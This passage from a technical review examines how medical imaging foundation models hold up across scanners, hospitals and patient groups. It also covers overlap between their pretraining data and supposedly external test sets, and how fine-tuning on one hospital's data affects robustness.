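A second experiment isolated the effect of the scanner, which a single external test would have mixed with the effect of the laboratory. Chai and colleagues took eight cases of each tumour, all stained at the home hospital, and scanned every slide on three machines. They trained a separate classifier on each machine's scans and tested all of them on Aperio scans. TITAN and UNI-v2 stayed accurate whichever machine had produced the training scans. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and the ResNet-50 did noticeably worse when the machines differed, even though Virchow had been the most robust to new laboratories and UNI-v2 had lost more accuracy there.

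For their most carefully controlled slides, the researchers cut thin sections from one tumour of each type, sent them to 30 laboratories for staining, and scanned them on all three machines. They used these slides to map colours and embeddings, not to measure accuracy. UNI-v2's embeddings formed a group for each diagnosis, with smaller groups inside it for each scanner, even though UNI-v2 had classified well across scanners on other slides. Chai and colleagues take the main groups as a sign that the encoder captures biology. However, each diagnosis came from a single patient, so the groups could instead reflect differences between the patients' tissue.

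Other groups have scanned the same tissue repeatedly. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, so any difference in a model's output for the same sample must come from the scan. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) also used a multi-scanner dataset and found that foundation models still show scanner bias.

#### New slides from the same hospital

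PANDA-PLUS-Bench, Ebbert and Della Corte's prostate benchmark, keeps the hospital the same and changes only the slide and its patient. The classifier labels each patch as benign or as one of three cancer growth patterns. Telling pattern 3 from pattern 4 matters most, because the difference can determine whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

The classifier was 72% to 80% accurate, depending on the encoder, when it was trained and tested on patches from the same slide. Accuracy fell by 20 to 27 points, to between 47% and 60%, when it was trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth.

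Part of this loss may come from the mix of patterns on each slide. Based on the listed patch counts, always naming a slide's own most common class would be right 55% of the time on average, while always answering "pattern 4", the most common class overall, would be right 46% of the time. Naming each slide's most common class would therefore gain 9 points without any knowledge of tissue. On new slides, six of the seven encoders had accuracies of 47% to 52%, only 1 to 6 points better than always answering "pattern 4".

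One of Virchow2's scores is also doubtful. The table lists its accuracy as 71.8% within slides and 47.2% across them, a difference of 24.6 points, but lists the gap as 20.2. If the gap and the within-slide accuracy are correct, Virchow2 was about 52% accurate on new slides. That would make it one of the better encoders on this test, and a weaker example of an encoder with a faint slide signature and poor accuracy.

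Ebbert and Della Corte repeated the tests with altered patches. Removing all colour lowered accuracy on new slides by 0.5 to 4 points, and the slide was still easy to identify. Much of what identifies a slide must therefore be texture or structure, which colour correction can't remove. All the alterations together reduced accuracy on new slides to between 44% and 57%. They appear to have altered the training and test patches alike, so these results don't show how well a classifier would perform on an unfamiliar stain.

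#### Why a synthetic change may not match a new hospital

Image changes made in software are usually simpler than the differences between real hospitals. Juodelyte and colleagues acknowledge that their tags and smoothing lack the variety of real artefacts. Moving a model to a new hospital also changes several things at once, including the patients and the labels, and no image filter reproduces that. For example, the oral cancer networks that Hua and Zhou tested coped with imitated stains but not with real slides from other institutions.

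The stress tests by Islam and colleagues show the same limit. Changing brightness, contrast or sharpness affected their chest X-ray networks in much the same way at Stanford and in Boston. On skin images, overall performance differed significantly among five real sources. Altered images are a useful test of those particular changes, but a network that passes could still fail at the next clinic for another reason.

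### Patient groups at one hospital

A model can also fail some patients at the hospital where it was trained, and another hospital may treat more of those patients. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, from Ben Glocker's group at Imperial College London, tested Google's CXR Foundation on 38,240 CheXpert images. The researchers trained three classifiers on CXR Foundation's fixed features and compared them with a DenseNet trained on CheXpert. They resampled the test images so that differences in age, race and disease frequency would not distort the comparison.

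Each model's threshold was set to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%, and Youden's index was then calculated. All three classifiers built on Google's features did worse than the DenseNet, especially on cardiomegaly. These classifiers also had larger gaps between patient groups. For recognising X-rays with no finding, their index was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than each model's average. For pleural effusion, it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients.

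Features from Google's encoder also differed more between patient groups than the DenseNet's did. The researchers reduced each model's features to the few directions along which images varied most, then compared sexes and races along the three directions most related to disease. Differences were significant in 10 of 12 comparisons for Google's encoder and 4 of 12 for the DenseNet. Some of this gap is expected because training on disease labels makes a network's main directions reflect disease more, while a general encoder keeps more information unrelated to disease.

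The comparison favours the DenseNet in other ways too. It had trained on 76,205 labelled images from the same hospital as the test, while Google's encoder had to stay frozen. The Imperial study acknowledges that freezing the encoder may explain part of the difference. One of the encoder's main selling points was also that it needs few labels. In Google's own study, it detected tuberculosis with an AUROC of 0.95 after training on 45 X-rays. A test at a third hospital, with few local labels for both models, would be closer to its intended use. The Imperial study still shows that a large pretraining collection did not prevent gaps between groups.

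Google does not seem to have published a direct reply. The closest is *Fairness of AI Models in Vector Embedded Chest X-Ray Representations* (Bahre, Hamidi and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Andrew Sellergren of Google, the first author of the original study of the encoder. It reports that embeddings carry weaker demographic signals than the images themselves, which may lead to fairer results without lower accuracy. However, *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* found significant traces of age, sex, ethnicity and insurance type in embeddings from CXR Foundation and BiomedCLIP.

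#### Stronger traces do not mean larger gaps

The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because a classifier may ignore traces of race in the features, just as it may ignore traces of the hospital. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), also from Glocker's group, tested this with a frozen RAD-DINO on MIMIC-CXR.

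One study compared a linear classifier on RAD-DINO's final embedding with a larger one that combines features from four of the model's layers. The larger classifier raised average AUROC over eight labels from 0.82 to 0.86. Race also became easier to predict, and the AUROC for identifying Black patients rose from 0.893 to 0.946. But gaps between groups did not grow consistently. Race was hardest to predict from early-layer features, yet these produced some of the largest gaps. The higher average AUROC also suggests that simple classifiers on one embedding, like those in the 2023 study, can understate how useful a frozen encoder's features are.

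#### CheXzero and missed disease

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero on five collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. They compared how often it underdiagnosed patients in different demographic groups, either by missing a disease or by calling a sick patient healthy. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more by sex, age and race than theirs did.

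In Boston, the model wrongly called X-rays normal more often for women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40. Among women, the rates for the youngest and oldest adults differed by about 20 percentage points. The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. This would happen if the model gave some groups lower scores but the same threshold applied to everyone, so a different threshold for each group might narrow the gaps. Younger patients may also have milder disease, which is harder to see.

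The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings the study covers in the Spanish PadChest collection. Some individual gaps are much less certain than they look. For multiple nodules, the gap between men and women was 24.1 points, with a confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0. There were only 102 cases, so an interval that accounted for which patients were sampled would extend nearly 20 points either side.

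Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a supervised DenseNet that was about equally accurate at recognising normal X-rays in Boston (AUROC 0.85 and 0.84). CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups in the Boston collection, which had supplied its pretraining images, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps in the four outside collections.

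## Overlap between pretraining data and supposedly external test sets

The test set for a pretrained model should be external to both the pretraining data and any labelled training data. Researchers often check for overlap only with the labelled data.

### Four degrees of overlap

Pretraining data can overlap with a test set in four ways:

- The same image is in both, perhaps resized or saved in another format.
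- The same patient is in both, in different images.
- The same institution supplied both, from different patients.
- The test set is a copy or subset of a pretraining collection, published under another name. It may have new file names and new labels, which makes the other three kinds of overlap hard to notice.

Overlap with the test set can raise a score even if pretraining used no labels. Contrastive learning may give the pretraining images more distinct embeddings than new images get, which would make them easier to classify later. A masked autoencoder learns details of the images it reconstructs. The risk is greater for image-text models, because a radiology report usually names the disease. If a test X-ray was in the pretraining data with its report, the model has more or less been trained on the answer.

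Sharing patients between the pretraining data and the test set can have a weaker version of the same effect, because two X-rays of one patient show the same ribs, the same pacemaker and often the same chronic disease. Sharing an institution has a different effect because the encoder has already adapted to that hospital's scanners or stains. The score may be a fair estimate for that hospital but too high for one that wasn't in the pretraining data.

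*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that dividing the labelled data by patient does not prevent overlap, because the test patients may still be in the pretraining data. The review also warns against calling a hospital unseen if developers used its unlabelled images for further pretraining. One remedy is to split the data by date. The developers of Prov-GigaPath pretrained it on data from before March 2023 and then tested it on 403 colorectal patients whose data came from after that month. This keeps the test images out of the pretraining data, but a date split alone does not ensure that they come from different hospitals.

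### Chest X-ray collections with several names

Many public chest X-ray test sets are parts of a few large collections. The table lists some that researchers use as separate datasets.

| Test set | Source of the images |
|---|---|
| RSNA pneumonia | ChestX-ray14 (NIH) |
| SIIM-ACR pneumothorax | ChestX-ray14 (NIH) |
| ChestX-Det10 | ChestX-ray14 (NIH) |
| CheXpert5x200 | CheXpert (Stanford) |
| PadChest20 and PadChest-GR | PadChest (Spain) |

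The RSNA images come from the NIH collection, ChestX-ray14, as RSNA states on its competition page. In *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe selecting 30,000 X-rays of 12,274 patients and giving each X-ray a new random identifier. They also published a list matching the new identifiers to the old ones, so anyone can remove the shared images. The pneumothorax images are also a subset of ChestX-ray14, according to *Leveraging anatomical constraints with uncertainty for pneumothorax segmentation*.

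The X-rays in the RSNA set all came from the NIH, but 18 radiologists from 16 institutions labelled them, so people understandably mistake the set for a multi-hospital collection. In their April 2026 study, Bouaziz and Chebouba describe it as compiled from multiple institutions and use it as a "held-out hospital", although they had pretrained their encoder on NIH images. They describe no step to remove the images shared between the pretraining and test data.

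They list 26,454 NIH training images, of the 112,120 in the full collection. If they drew these at random and used the same ones for pretraining, about 24% of the RSNA images were in the pretraining data. If they pretrained on the whole NIH collection, all of the RSNA images were. The overlap favours their X-ray encoder over the ImageNet one, whose pretraining included no NIH images. They then trained both encoders' pneumonia classifiers on NIH labels, so some test images may also have been in the labelled training data.

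Bouaziz and Chebouba's count of RSNA pneumonia cases is also too high. They list 9,555 positive images, whereas *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* lists 6,012. Both list 20,672 negative images. The competition's radiologists marked each suspicious area separately, so Bouaziz and Chebouba may have counted an X-ray once for every marked area.

RAD-DINO has a similar problem. It calls the RSNA set external, but the RSNA images come from ChestX-ray14, one of the encoder's pretraining sources. The test set therefore shares a hospital with the pretraining data, and it shares images too unless they were removed before pretraining.

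Test sets that share a source also look more independent than they are. *GLINT* (2026), which introduces an image-text model for radiology, uses four chest X-ray collections to test classification after further training: ChestX-ray14, RSNA, SIIM and VinDr-CXR. The first three consist of NIH images, so good results on all three are closer to one independent result than to three.

Some researchers do guard against overlap. The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) took some of its evaluation images from PadChest-GR and told teams to avoid models whose PadChest pretraining data might include those images. Bouaziz and colleagues (August 2026) excluded a model pretrained on the Indiana collection from their external results for that collection.

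#### CXR-CLIP's checkpoints

The CXR-CLIP models have different pretraining data, so a test set can be external for some of them and not others. *CXR-CLIP* (You, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents three pairs of models, each made up of a ResNet-50 and a small Swin transformer. The first pair was trained on MIMIC-CXR, the second on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and the third on those two plus ChestX-ray14. CheXpert is therefore external for the first pair only.

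The developers kept the 1,000 images of CheXpert5x200 out of pretraining, which prevents overlap of images but not of hospitals. Adding the rest of CheXpert to the pretraining data raised zero-shot accuracy on those 1,000 images by 5.5 to 5.8 points. Some of this gain may come from having more X-rays, because zero-shot AUROC on VinDr-CXR, a dataset from Hanoi, also rose by more than 4 points.

Adding ChestX-ray14 created a more serious overlap. The developers list 112,119 training and validation images from it, one fewer than the whole collection, and used 80% of them for pretraining. About 80% of the RSNA and SIIM test images should therefore also have been in the pretraining data, unless the developers removed them. Their description of the datasets doesn't mention removing any, yet they call their test sets external.

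The models with and without ChestX-ray14 provide a rough natural experiment. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, after the developers added ChestX-ray14. Each cell lists ResNet-50 first, then the Swin transformer.

| Test set | Images in ChestX-ray14? | Zero-shot | Trained on 10% of labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIIM pneumothorax | Yes | −1.2 / +3.5 | +3.1 / +3.3 | +2.1 / +2.8 |
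| RSNA pneumonia | Yes | +0.1 / −4.4 | +0.2 / +1.1 | +0.4 / +1.0 |
| VinDr-CXR | No | −4.9 / −3.8 | −1.2 / +1.9 | −1.1 / +2.3 |

VinDr-CXR is a control because its images come from a different source. In all six comparisons, the change was more favourable on SIIM than on VinDr-CXR, which is what we would expect if overlap inflated the SIIM scores. On RSNA, the change was more favourable than on VinDr-CXR for the ResNet-50, but slightly less favourable for the Swin transformer.

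Labels could explain the difference between SIIM and RSNA. The developers turned ChestX-ray14's labels, which include pneumothorax, into sentences for pretraining, so the models had probably learned the answers for many SIIM images. Radiologists relabelled the RSNA images for pneumonia, so the NIH's original labels would have helped less there. The three test sets also cover different findings, and some of SIIM's gain may just come from more training on pneumothorax.

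### RETFound and Moorfields

Moorfields Eye Hospital supplied most of RETFound's pretraining images and the patients for its internal tests of illness prediction, so some patients may be in both datasets. Someone with diabetes who later had a stroke, for example, could be in both unless the team removed such patients.

Such overlap would not explain RETFound's lead over SSL-Retinal, which learned from the same retinal images. But it could give RETFound an advantage over DINOv2, which was not pretrained on Moorfields images. The results from Hou and colleagues provide a partial check, because none of RETFound's pretraining images came from UK Biobank. If overlap were the whole reason for RETFound's lead at Moorfields, the lead should disappear in UK Biobank. It did for stroke, but not for heart failure or heart attack, so overlap seems unlikely to be the main reason for the lead on those two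 diseases.

The remaining tenth of RETFound's fundus photographs came from EyePACS, a US screening programme for diabetic eye disease that released many of its images for a Kaggle competition. Those images would therefore not be an external test set for RETFound. The two broadest comparisons discussed earlier avoid this problem because neither the five collections that Hou and colleagues used for eye disease nor the ten in FOCUS include EyePACS. But Google tested MedSigLIP on EyePACS, although the model's pretraining had included images and labels from the same programme.

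### Shared patients in pathology benchmarks

Overlap is easier to measure in pathology, because every slide in TCGA has a code that identifies the institution, the patient and the slide. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, used these codes in a July 2026 audit of models that answer written questions about slides. They compared eight training sets with four test sets and calculated

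patient overlap = (test patients who are also in the training data) / (all test patients)

site overlap = (test institutions that are also in the training data) / (all test institutions)

The second formula counts institutions, not slides, so an institution with one test slide matters as much as one with a hundred. The table shows some of the pairs. (The 100% site overlap in the first row follows from the 100% patient overlap.)

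| Training set | Test set | Patient overlap | Site overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-Bench | WSI-VQA | 100% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction++ | WSI-VQA | 66.3% | 94.7% |
| WSI-VQA | WSI-VQA | 0% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction++ | SlideBench-VQA | 0% | 85.5% |
| SlideInstruction+ | SlideBench-VQA | 0% | 11.0% |

WSI-VQA correctly puts different patients in its training and test sets, but every test patient came from an institution that is also in the training set. In WSI-Bench, 83.1% of the patients in the test set are also in the training set. The audit's headline range of 92.3% to 100% is for the overlap of WSI-Bench's training data with SlideBench-VQA and WSI-VQA. For other pairs, patient overlap ranges from zero to 94.3%.

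#### How much did the overlap raise scores?

Zhang, Kang and colleagues argue that the highest published accuracies occur where overlap is greatest. Scores on SlideBench-VQA do not follow that pattern closely. WSI-LLaVA scored 82.5% with 92.3% of test patients in its training data, and SlideChat scored 81.2% with none. PathGen-LLaVA scored 46.5% despite an overlap of 94.3%.

The better test uses one benchmark, SlideBench-VQA, and compares WSI-LLaVA's results on patients who were in its training data with its results on patients who were not.

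| Questions | Patients in the training data | Patients not in the training data | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 |
| Endometrial cancer only | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 |
| Microscopy | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 |
| Diagnosis | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 |

The audit describes these as four independent subsets with gaps in the same direction, but they seem to reuse the same answers. The endometrial questions are part of the first row. The 14 microscopy and 44 diagnosis questions about new patients add up to the 58 in the first row, and their correct answers (9 and 27) add up to its 36. The evidence therefore appears to be a single comparison with 58 questions about new patients. Treating each answer as independent gives the 3.8-point gap a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to 17. The overlap between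 pretraining and test data is certain, but it could have inflated accuracy by a large amount or not at all.

The audit covers instruction tuning, a later stage in which a language model learns from written questions and answers about slides while the image encoder stays frozen. Zhang, Kang and colleagues did not audit the encoders' own pretraining because developers rarely publish those data. The results therefore do not apply directly to encoders such as CONCH or Virchow2. The pathology benchmark by Neidlinger and colleagues avoids the most obvious overlap because its test patients came from outside TCGA.

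#### A benchmark with separate sites

Several of the same researchers followed the audit with a new benchmark in September 2026. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents CleanSlide, which has 148,654 multiple-choice questions about 9,985 TCGA slides. Its training, validation and test sets share no patients or institutions.

That separation applies only to models trained on CleanSlide's own training set. SlideChat and WSI-LLaVA were trained on other sets of TCGA slides, which may include CleanSlide's test patients, and some of CleanSlide's questions come from the older benchmarks. The comparison with these two models is therefore not free of overlap, although any overlap would favour them.

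The researchers' own model, PairSlide, was 77.8% accurate on TCGA institutions that were absent from its training set, but 57.6% accurate on CPTAC and 59.0% on BCNB, two collections from outside TCGA. A site-separated test within TCGA may therefore be much easier than a test on another collection, though the drop of about 20 points is not a clean measure of robustness because the questions also differ. CleanSlide has no matching test in which institutions overlap, so it can't show how much separating them lowers a score.

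Another of its tests helps explain the uncertain gap in the July audit. On questions that three general models got wrong without seeing the slide, WSI-LLaVA was 46.6% accurate with the slide and 43.4% accurate with a blank image. Since the slide adds so little to its accuracy, the model cannot gain much from having processed that slide before, though it could gain more from having trained on similar questions about the same patient.

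### Duplicates that did not raise scores

In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (October 2026), Vangala, Guda and colleagues audited three popular public collections of brain tumour MRI. They found severe overlap between labelled training and test data, but it had almost no effect on measured accuracy. They did not study overlap with pretraining data, though the same methods would apply to it.

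To find duplicates, the researchers shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels and correlated each test image with each training image, counting a correlation of 0.98 or more as a match. In the largest collection, Nickparvar, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a match in the training set. They could trace only 201 test images to a patient, but 95.5% of those came from a patient who was also in the training set.

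The audit also found that Nickparvar reuses 82.9% of the images in SARTAJ, an older collection. A researcher who trains on all of Nickparvar and uses SARTAJ as an external test set is mostly testing on training images.

Vangala and colleagues then trained nine networks on Nickparvar's training set and tested them with and without the 460 duplicates. Removing the duplicates raised balanced accuracy by 0.009 on average. The best network scored 0.950 both times.

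The overlap could still have inflated accuracy. The duplicates made up 29% of the test set, so even if accuracy on them were 10 points higher than on the rest, removing them would lower the overall score by only about 3 points. The duplicates may also have been harder, which would offset any benefit from memorising them. The researchers tried to check this with two models that had not trained on the collections, but one did better on the duplicates and the other did worse.

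The remaining test images were not independent of the training data either. Many probably came from patients who were also in the training data, and all came from the same merged sources. The images without tumours came from one source and the tumour images from others, so a model could infer the diagnosis by recognising the source. A classifier that used only file properties, such as image dimensions and compression settings, distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.989 for the best network. Deleting duplicates does not remove this shortcut, so a stable score afterwards does not show that a benchmark is sound.

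### Detecting overlap when the pretraining data are private

Researchers can check for overlap by matching identifiers only when developers publish their pretraining data. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, June 2026) tested four indirect methods on open vision-language models and public sets of questions about medical images.

Two of the methods failed. One scores each answer by the probability a model assigns to its least likely words, then looks for answers where that score is far above the median for the other models. The other checks whether the same 25 questions are unusually easy for different models. Both seemed to find contamination, but they produced the same signal for BLIP-2, an older general model that was unlikely to have trained on medical questions. The first method goes wrong when some models have low scores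 on every answer, because they pull down the median and make the remaining models look as if they had memorised the test.

A third method was more reliable. A model that has never trained on a benchmark should not assign the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a random order. Xu and colleagues compared the published order with 10,000 shuffled ones. On a public copy of the OmniMedVQA benchmark, the test flagged all five medical and general models but not BLIP-2. It also raised one false alarm, on a pathology benchmark, which the researchers recognized because the test flagged BLIP-2 there too. The method needs a model that assigns probabilities to text, so it cannot test an image-only encoder such as RETFound or RAD-DINO.

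The fourth method, which can be used with image encoders, looks for test images that closely resemble images in a likely pretraining source. Xu and colleagues searched 1.85 million figures from medical articles and found very close matches for 19.8% of the images in SLAKE, a set of questions about scans. A stricter search found matches for 4.2%. Among 20 flagged images they checked, nearly all the matches showed a different patient in the same kind of scan, taken from the same angle.

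Medical images are prone to such false matches because most scans of the same body part look alike. Vangala and colleagues found that a standard image fingerprint flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection as duplicates, although their stricter checks found no duplicates.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues propose another test for private data. They train a probe to identify patients from an encoder's features and treat success as a sign of contamination. Their probe picked the right patient for 14.0% of slides with CONCH and 20.3% with TITAN, 45 and 65 times the rate expected by chance. This does not establish that the patients were in the pretraining data, because two slides from one patient often show the same tumour with the same stain, and an encoder could give them similar embeddings without having been trained on either.

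### Experiments with test images in pretraining

The most direct way to measure the effect is to pretrain an encoder with and without the test images. The closest experiment used everyday photographs. *EVA-02* (2023) pretrained two versions of a general image encoder to predict hidden parts of unlabelled images. One version's pretraining data included all the test images from Objects365, an object-detection dataset, and about 15,000 of the 20,000 validation images from another dataset, LVIS. The other version was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Including these images had little effect on the final scores.

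This is reassuring about pretraining without labels, but the two pretraining collections also differed in size and content, which could have hidden a small effect. Object detection requires a lot of further training with labels, which may reduce the effect of anything the encoder memorized. A linear probe trained on a few hundred cases, using a frozen medical encoder, might be more sensitive to overlap.

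Leaks look more serious when the pretraining images come with text. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) tested a CLIP-style model without further training. Its accuracy was 14.1 points higher on test images with near-identical copies in the pretraining data than on those without. However, photographs that people copy often may also be easier to recognise, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

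*A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (2023), which introduces the pathology encoder UNI, left TCGA tasks with no external test group out of its comparisons because two rival encoders, CTransPath and REMEDIS, had been pretrained on almost all TCGA slides. The paper also cites earlier evidence from pathology that scores can be too high when an encoder has trained on the test images, even without labels.

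No published study seems to have measured each degree of overlap separately for a medical encoder. Work on the CXR-CLIP models comes closest, but their pretraining included labels.

A cleaner experiment would choose test patients from one hospital and pretrain the same encoder four times on equal numbers of images. The first pretraining set would exclude all images from that hospital. The second would include images of its other patients, the third would add different images of the test patients, and the fourth would add the test images. Comparing each encoder with the one before it would show how much the test score rises when the pretraining data share a hospital, a patient or an image with the test set.

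## What fine-tuning on one hospital's data does to robustness

A hospital that adopts a pretrained encoder often trains it further on its own labelled images. This usually improves results on local patients. It can also erase some of what the encoder learned from other hospitals, and a test on local images will not show this loss.

A linear probe avoids this risk by leaving the encoder frozen. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning can do worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar images. They attribute this to fine-tuning distorting the pretrained features, which can happen even when the local data contains no misleading shortcut.

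### How fine-tuning distorts good features

A classifier built on an encoder ends in a head, a final layer that turns the features into a prediction. Here is a small example with invented numbers. Two signs in an image, *x*₁ and *x*₂, contribute equally to the severity of a disease:

severity = 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂

Pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, *x*₁ + *x*₂, so the head only has to multiply it by 2. But *x*₂ is zero in every patient at the local hospital, perhaps because patients with that sign go elsewhere.

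1. A linear probe keeps the feature and learns only the multiplier. The local data are enough to find the right value, 2, and the model is then correct for every patient, including those with the second sign.
2. Fine-tuning starts with an untrained head, say a multiplier of 0, and adjusts the head and the encoder together. Each update to an encoder weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. The weight on *x*₁ therefore grows, while the weight on *x*₂ never changes, because *x*₂ is always zero.
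3. Training ends when the multiplier times the weight on *x*₁ equals 2. With very small training steps, the weight on *x*₁ has by then grown from 1 to 1.60, and the multiplier has reached 1.25.
4. The weight on *x*₂ is still 1, so the model computes 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂. It is perfect at the local hospital, but elsewhere it underestimates the effect of the second sign by more than a third.

In the linear classifier that Cohen-Wang and colleagues analysed, fine-tuning leaves pretrained weights unchanged in directions where the local data never vary. The weight on *x*₂ does not change here either, but the head has adapted to the larger weight on *x*₁ and no longer matches the weight on *x*₂.

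Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with two linear layers. Suppose the pretrained features are perfect and the new images vary in directions missing from the training data. A linear probe then has no error on the new images. Apart from special cases, a fine-tuned model's error on them stays above zero throughout training, so stopping early cannot eliminate it. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on local data, because a probe cannot correct the features.

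Across ten shifts between sets of photographs, drawings and satellite images, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on images like those used in training, and the probe averaged 82.9%. On the shifted images, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and the probe 66.2%.

Most of that 7-point gap comes from three test sets with very large shifts, such as from sketches to photographs and paintings. On the other seven, the probe led by only 1.2 points on average. Fine-tuning did better on the two test sets whose creators had tried to reproduce the original data, by 9.6 points on one and 1.8 on the other. It could also do better when the pretrained features were weaker.

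The satellite test may be the closest parallel to a new hospital, because models trained on images from North America were tested on images from Africa and Europe. Fine-tuning scored higher than the comparison method on North American images (56.5% vs. 49.1%) but lower on images from Africa and Europe (32.0% vs. 36.6%).

Kumar and colleagues also checked the proposed mechanism by measuring how far fine-tuning moved each image's features. On a set of animal photographs, the average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The familiar images' features moved farther, as predicted, but the difference was small, so it may not explain the whole loss of robustness.

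### Probing first, or averaging the weights

One remedy is to train a linear probe and then use it as the starting head for fine-tuning. In the example above, the multiplier would start at 2 and the local error would already be zero, so fine-tuning would change nothing. Real encoders still change, but on the animal photographs their features moved only about a seventeenth as far as with ordinary fine-tuning. Across all the shifts, this method averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar images and 68.9% on shifted ones, better than linear probing or fine-tuning alone.

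Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, propose another remedy, called WiSE-FT. They fine-tune a model such as CLIP as usual and then average each weight with its earlier value:

final weights = (1 − α) × (weights before fine-tuning) + α × (weights after fine-tuning)

They recommend an α of 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. In the invented example, averaging the probed model with the fine-tuned one gives about 2.11*x*₁ + 1.62*x*₂. This recovers half of the lost sensitivity to the second sign but adds a small error on local patients.

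Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks works because the fine-tuned network started from the original, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. The averaged model is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than the original.

On five shifted versions of ImageNet, WiSE-FT was 4 to 6 points more accurate than earlier methods, and it also improved accuracy on ImageNet itself. On six other shifts, including satellite images and wildlife cameras, it was 1.7 to 23.2 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning and lost at most 0.3 points on the original data.

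Wortsman and colleagues also found that small changes in training settings could greatly change a fine-tuned model's accuracy under distribution shift, and that the best settings could not be identified from accuracy on the original data. A hospital that chooses its learning rate using only local images likewise can't tell which rate will work best at other hospitals.

### Medical models fine-tuned on one source

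Lin and Heckel trained MRI reconstruction networks on 13 datasets of brain, knee and prostate scans and then fine-tuned them on one of four new datasets. Each fine-tuned network improved on its new dataset but did worse on the others than before.

They saw a related effect without any fine-tuning. When they trained a network on one type of brain scan, its performance on knee scans improved for about 15 passes through the data and then fell, while its performance on brain scans kept improving slightly. Stopping training early helped here, unlike in the experiments on photographs. This may be because this network had to learn useful features first, whereas a pretrained encoder starts with them. Going from brains to knees is also a larger change than most moves between hospitals.

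Enda, Oda and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning Strategies for Pathological Foundation Models*, tested fine-tuning on a diagnostic task. They trained classifiers to recognise five types of brain tumour, using slides from 254 cases at Hokkaido University in Japan, then tested them on 698 cases from the public EBRAINS collection. The table gives macro recall, which is the share of each tumour type's cases that a model recognised, averaged over the five types.

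| Encoder | Hokkaido, frozen | Hokkaido, fine-tuned | EBRAINS, frozen | EBRAINS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI (pathology) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| CTransPath (pathology) | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-RS 50, ImageNet | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| ViT-Large, no pretraining | – | 0.83 | – | 0.54 |

Fine-tuning UNI made almost no difference in Hokkaido but lowered its score on EBRAINS by 4 points. For the weaker encoders, freezing had little or no advantage, which fits the condition that the pretrained features must be good. (The frozen ResNet did so badly even in Hokkaido that its classifier may not have trained properly.)

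Fine-tuning modestly reduced the number of cases UNI classified correctly, from 479 of 698 for the frozen version to 470 for the fine-tuned version. On the simpler task of telling gliomas, lymphomas and metastases apart, the number fell from 648 to 625.

Much of the gap in macro recall came from one kind of glioma, astrocytoma with a mutation in an *IDH* gene. The frozen version recognised 59% of these and the fine-tuned version 34%. Fine-tuning seemed to help with oligodendroglioma, a similar tumour, though not significantly. The Hokkaido data included only 26 astrocytomas and 24 oligodendrogliomas, so the model had few examples to learn from during fine-tuning to tell the two apart.

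Enda and colleagues also used one fixed learning rate for fine-tuning UNI, and a lower rate might have closed the gap. Their significance tests compare five training runs on the same EBRAINS cases, so they don't account for which patients were included.

Freezing the encoder did not remove every local bias. When the researchers raised the number of patches per case from 10 to 500, frozen Prov-GigaPath gained 0.056 in Hokkaido but lost 0.014 on EBRAINS. The encoder's features had not changed, so the classifier on top must have adapted to something specific to the Hokkaido slides.

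#### A direct test of pretraining

The same study includes a rare direct test of whether pretraining adds robustness. It compares two networks with the same ViT-Large design, one frozen with ImageNet weights and one trained from scratch. They were almost equally accurate in Hokkaido, with 217 and 215 of the 254 cases correct. On EBRAINS, the pretrained network classified 407 of 698 cases correctly, and the network trained from scratch classified 336 correctly.

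This matches result B in the earlier invented example, and the pretraining used everyday photographs. The comparison covers only one pair of networks and one outside dataset, but few others use networks so closely matched in design and internal score.

#### Weight averaging on lymph-node slides

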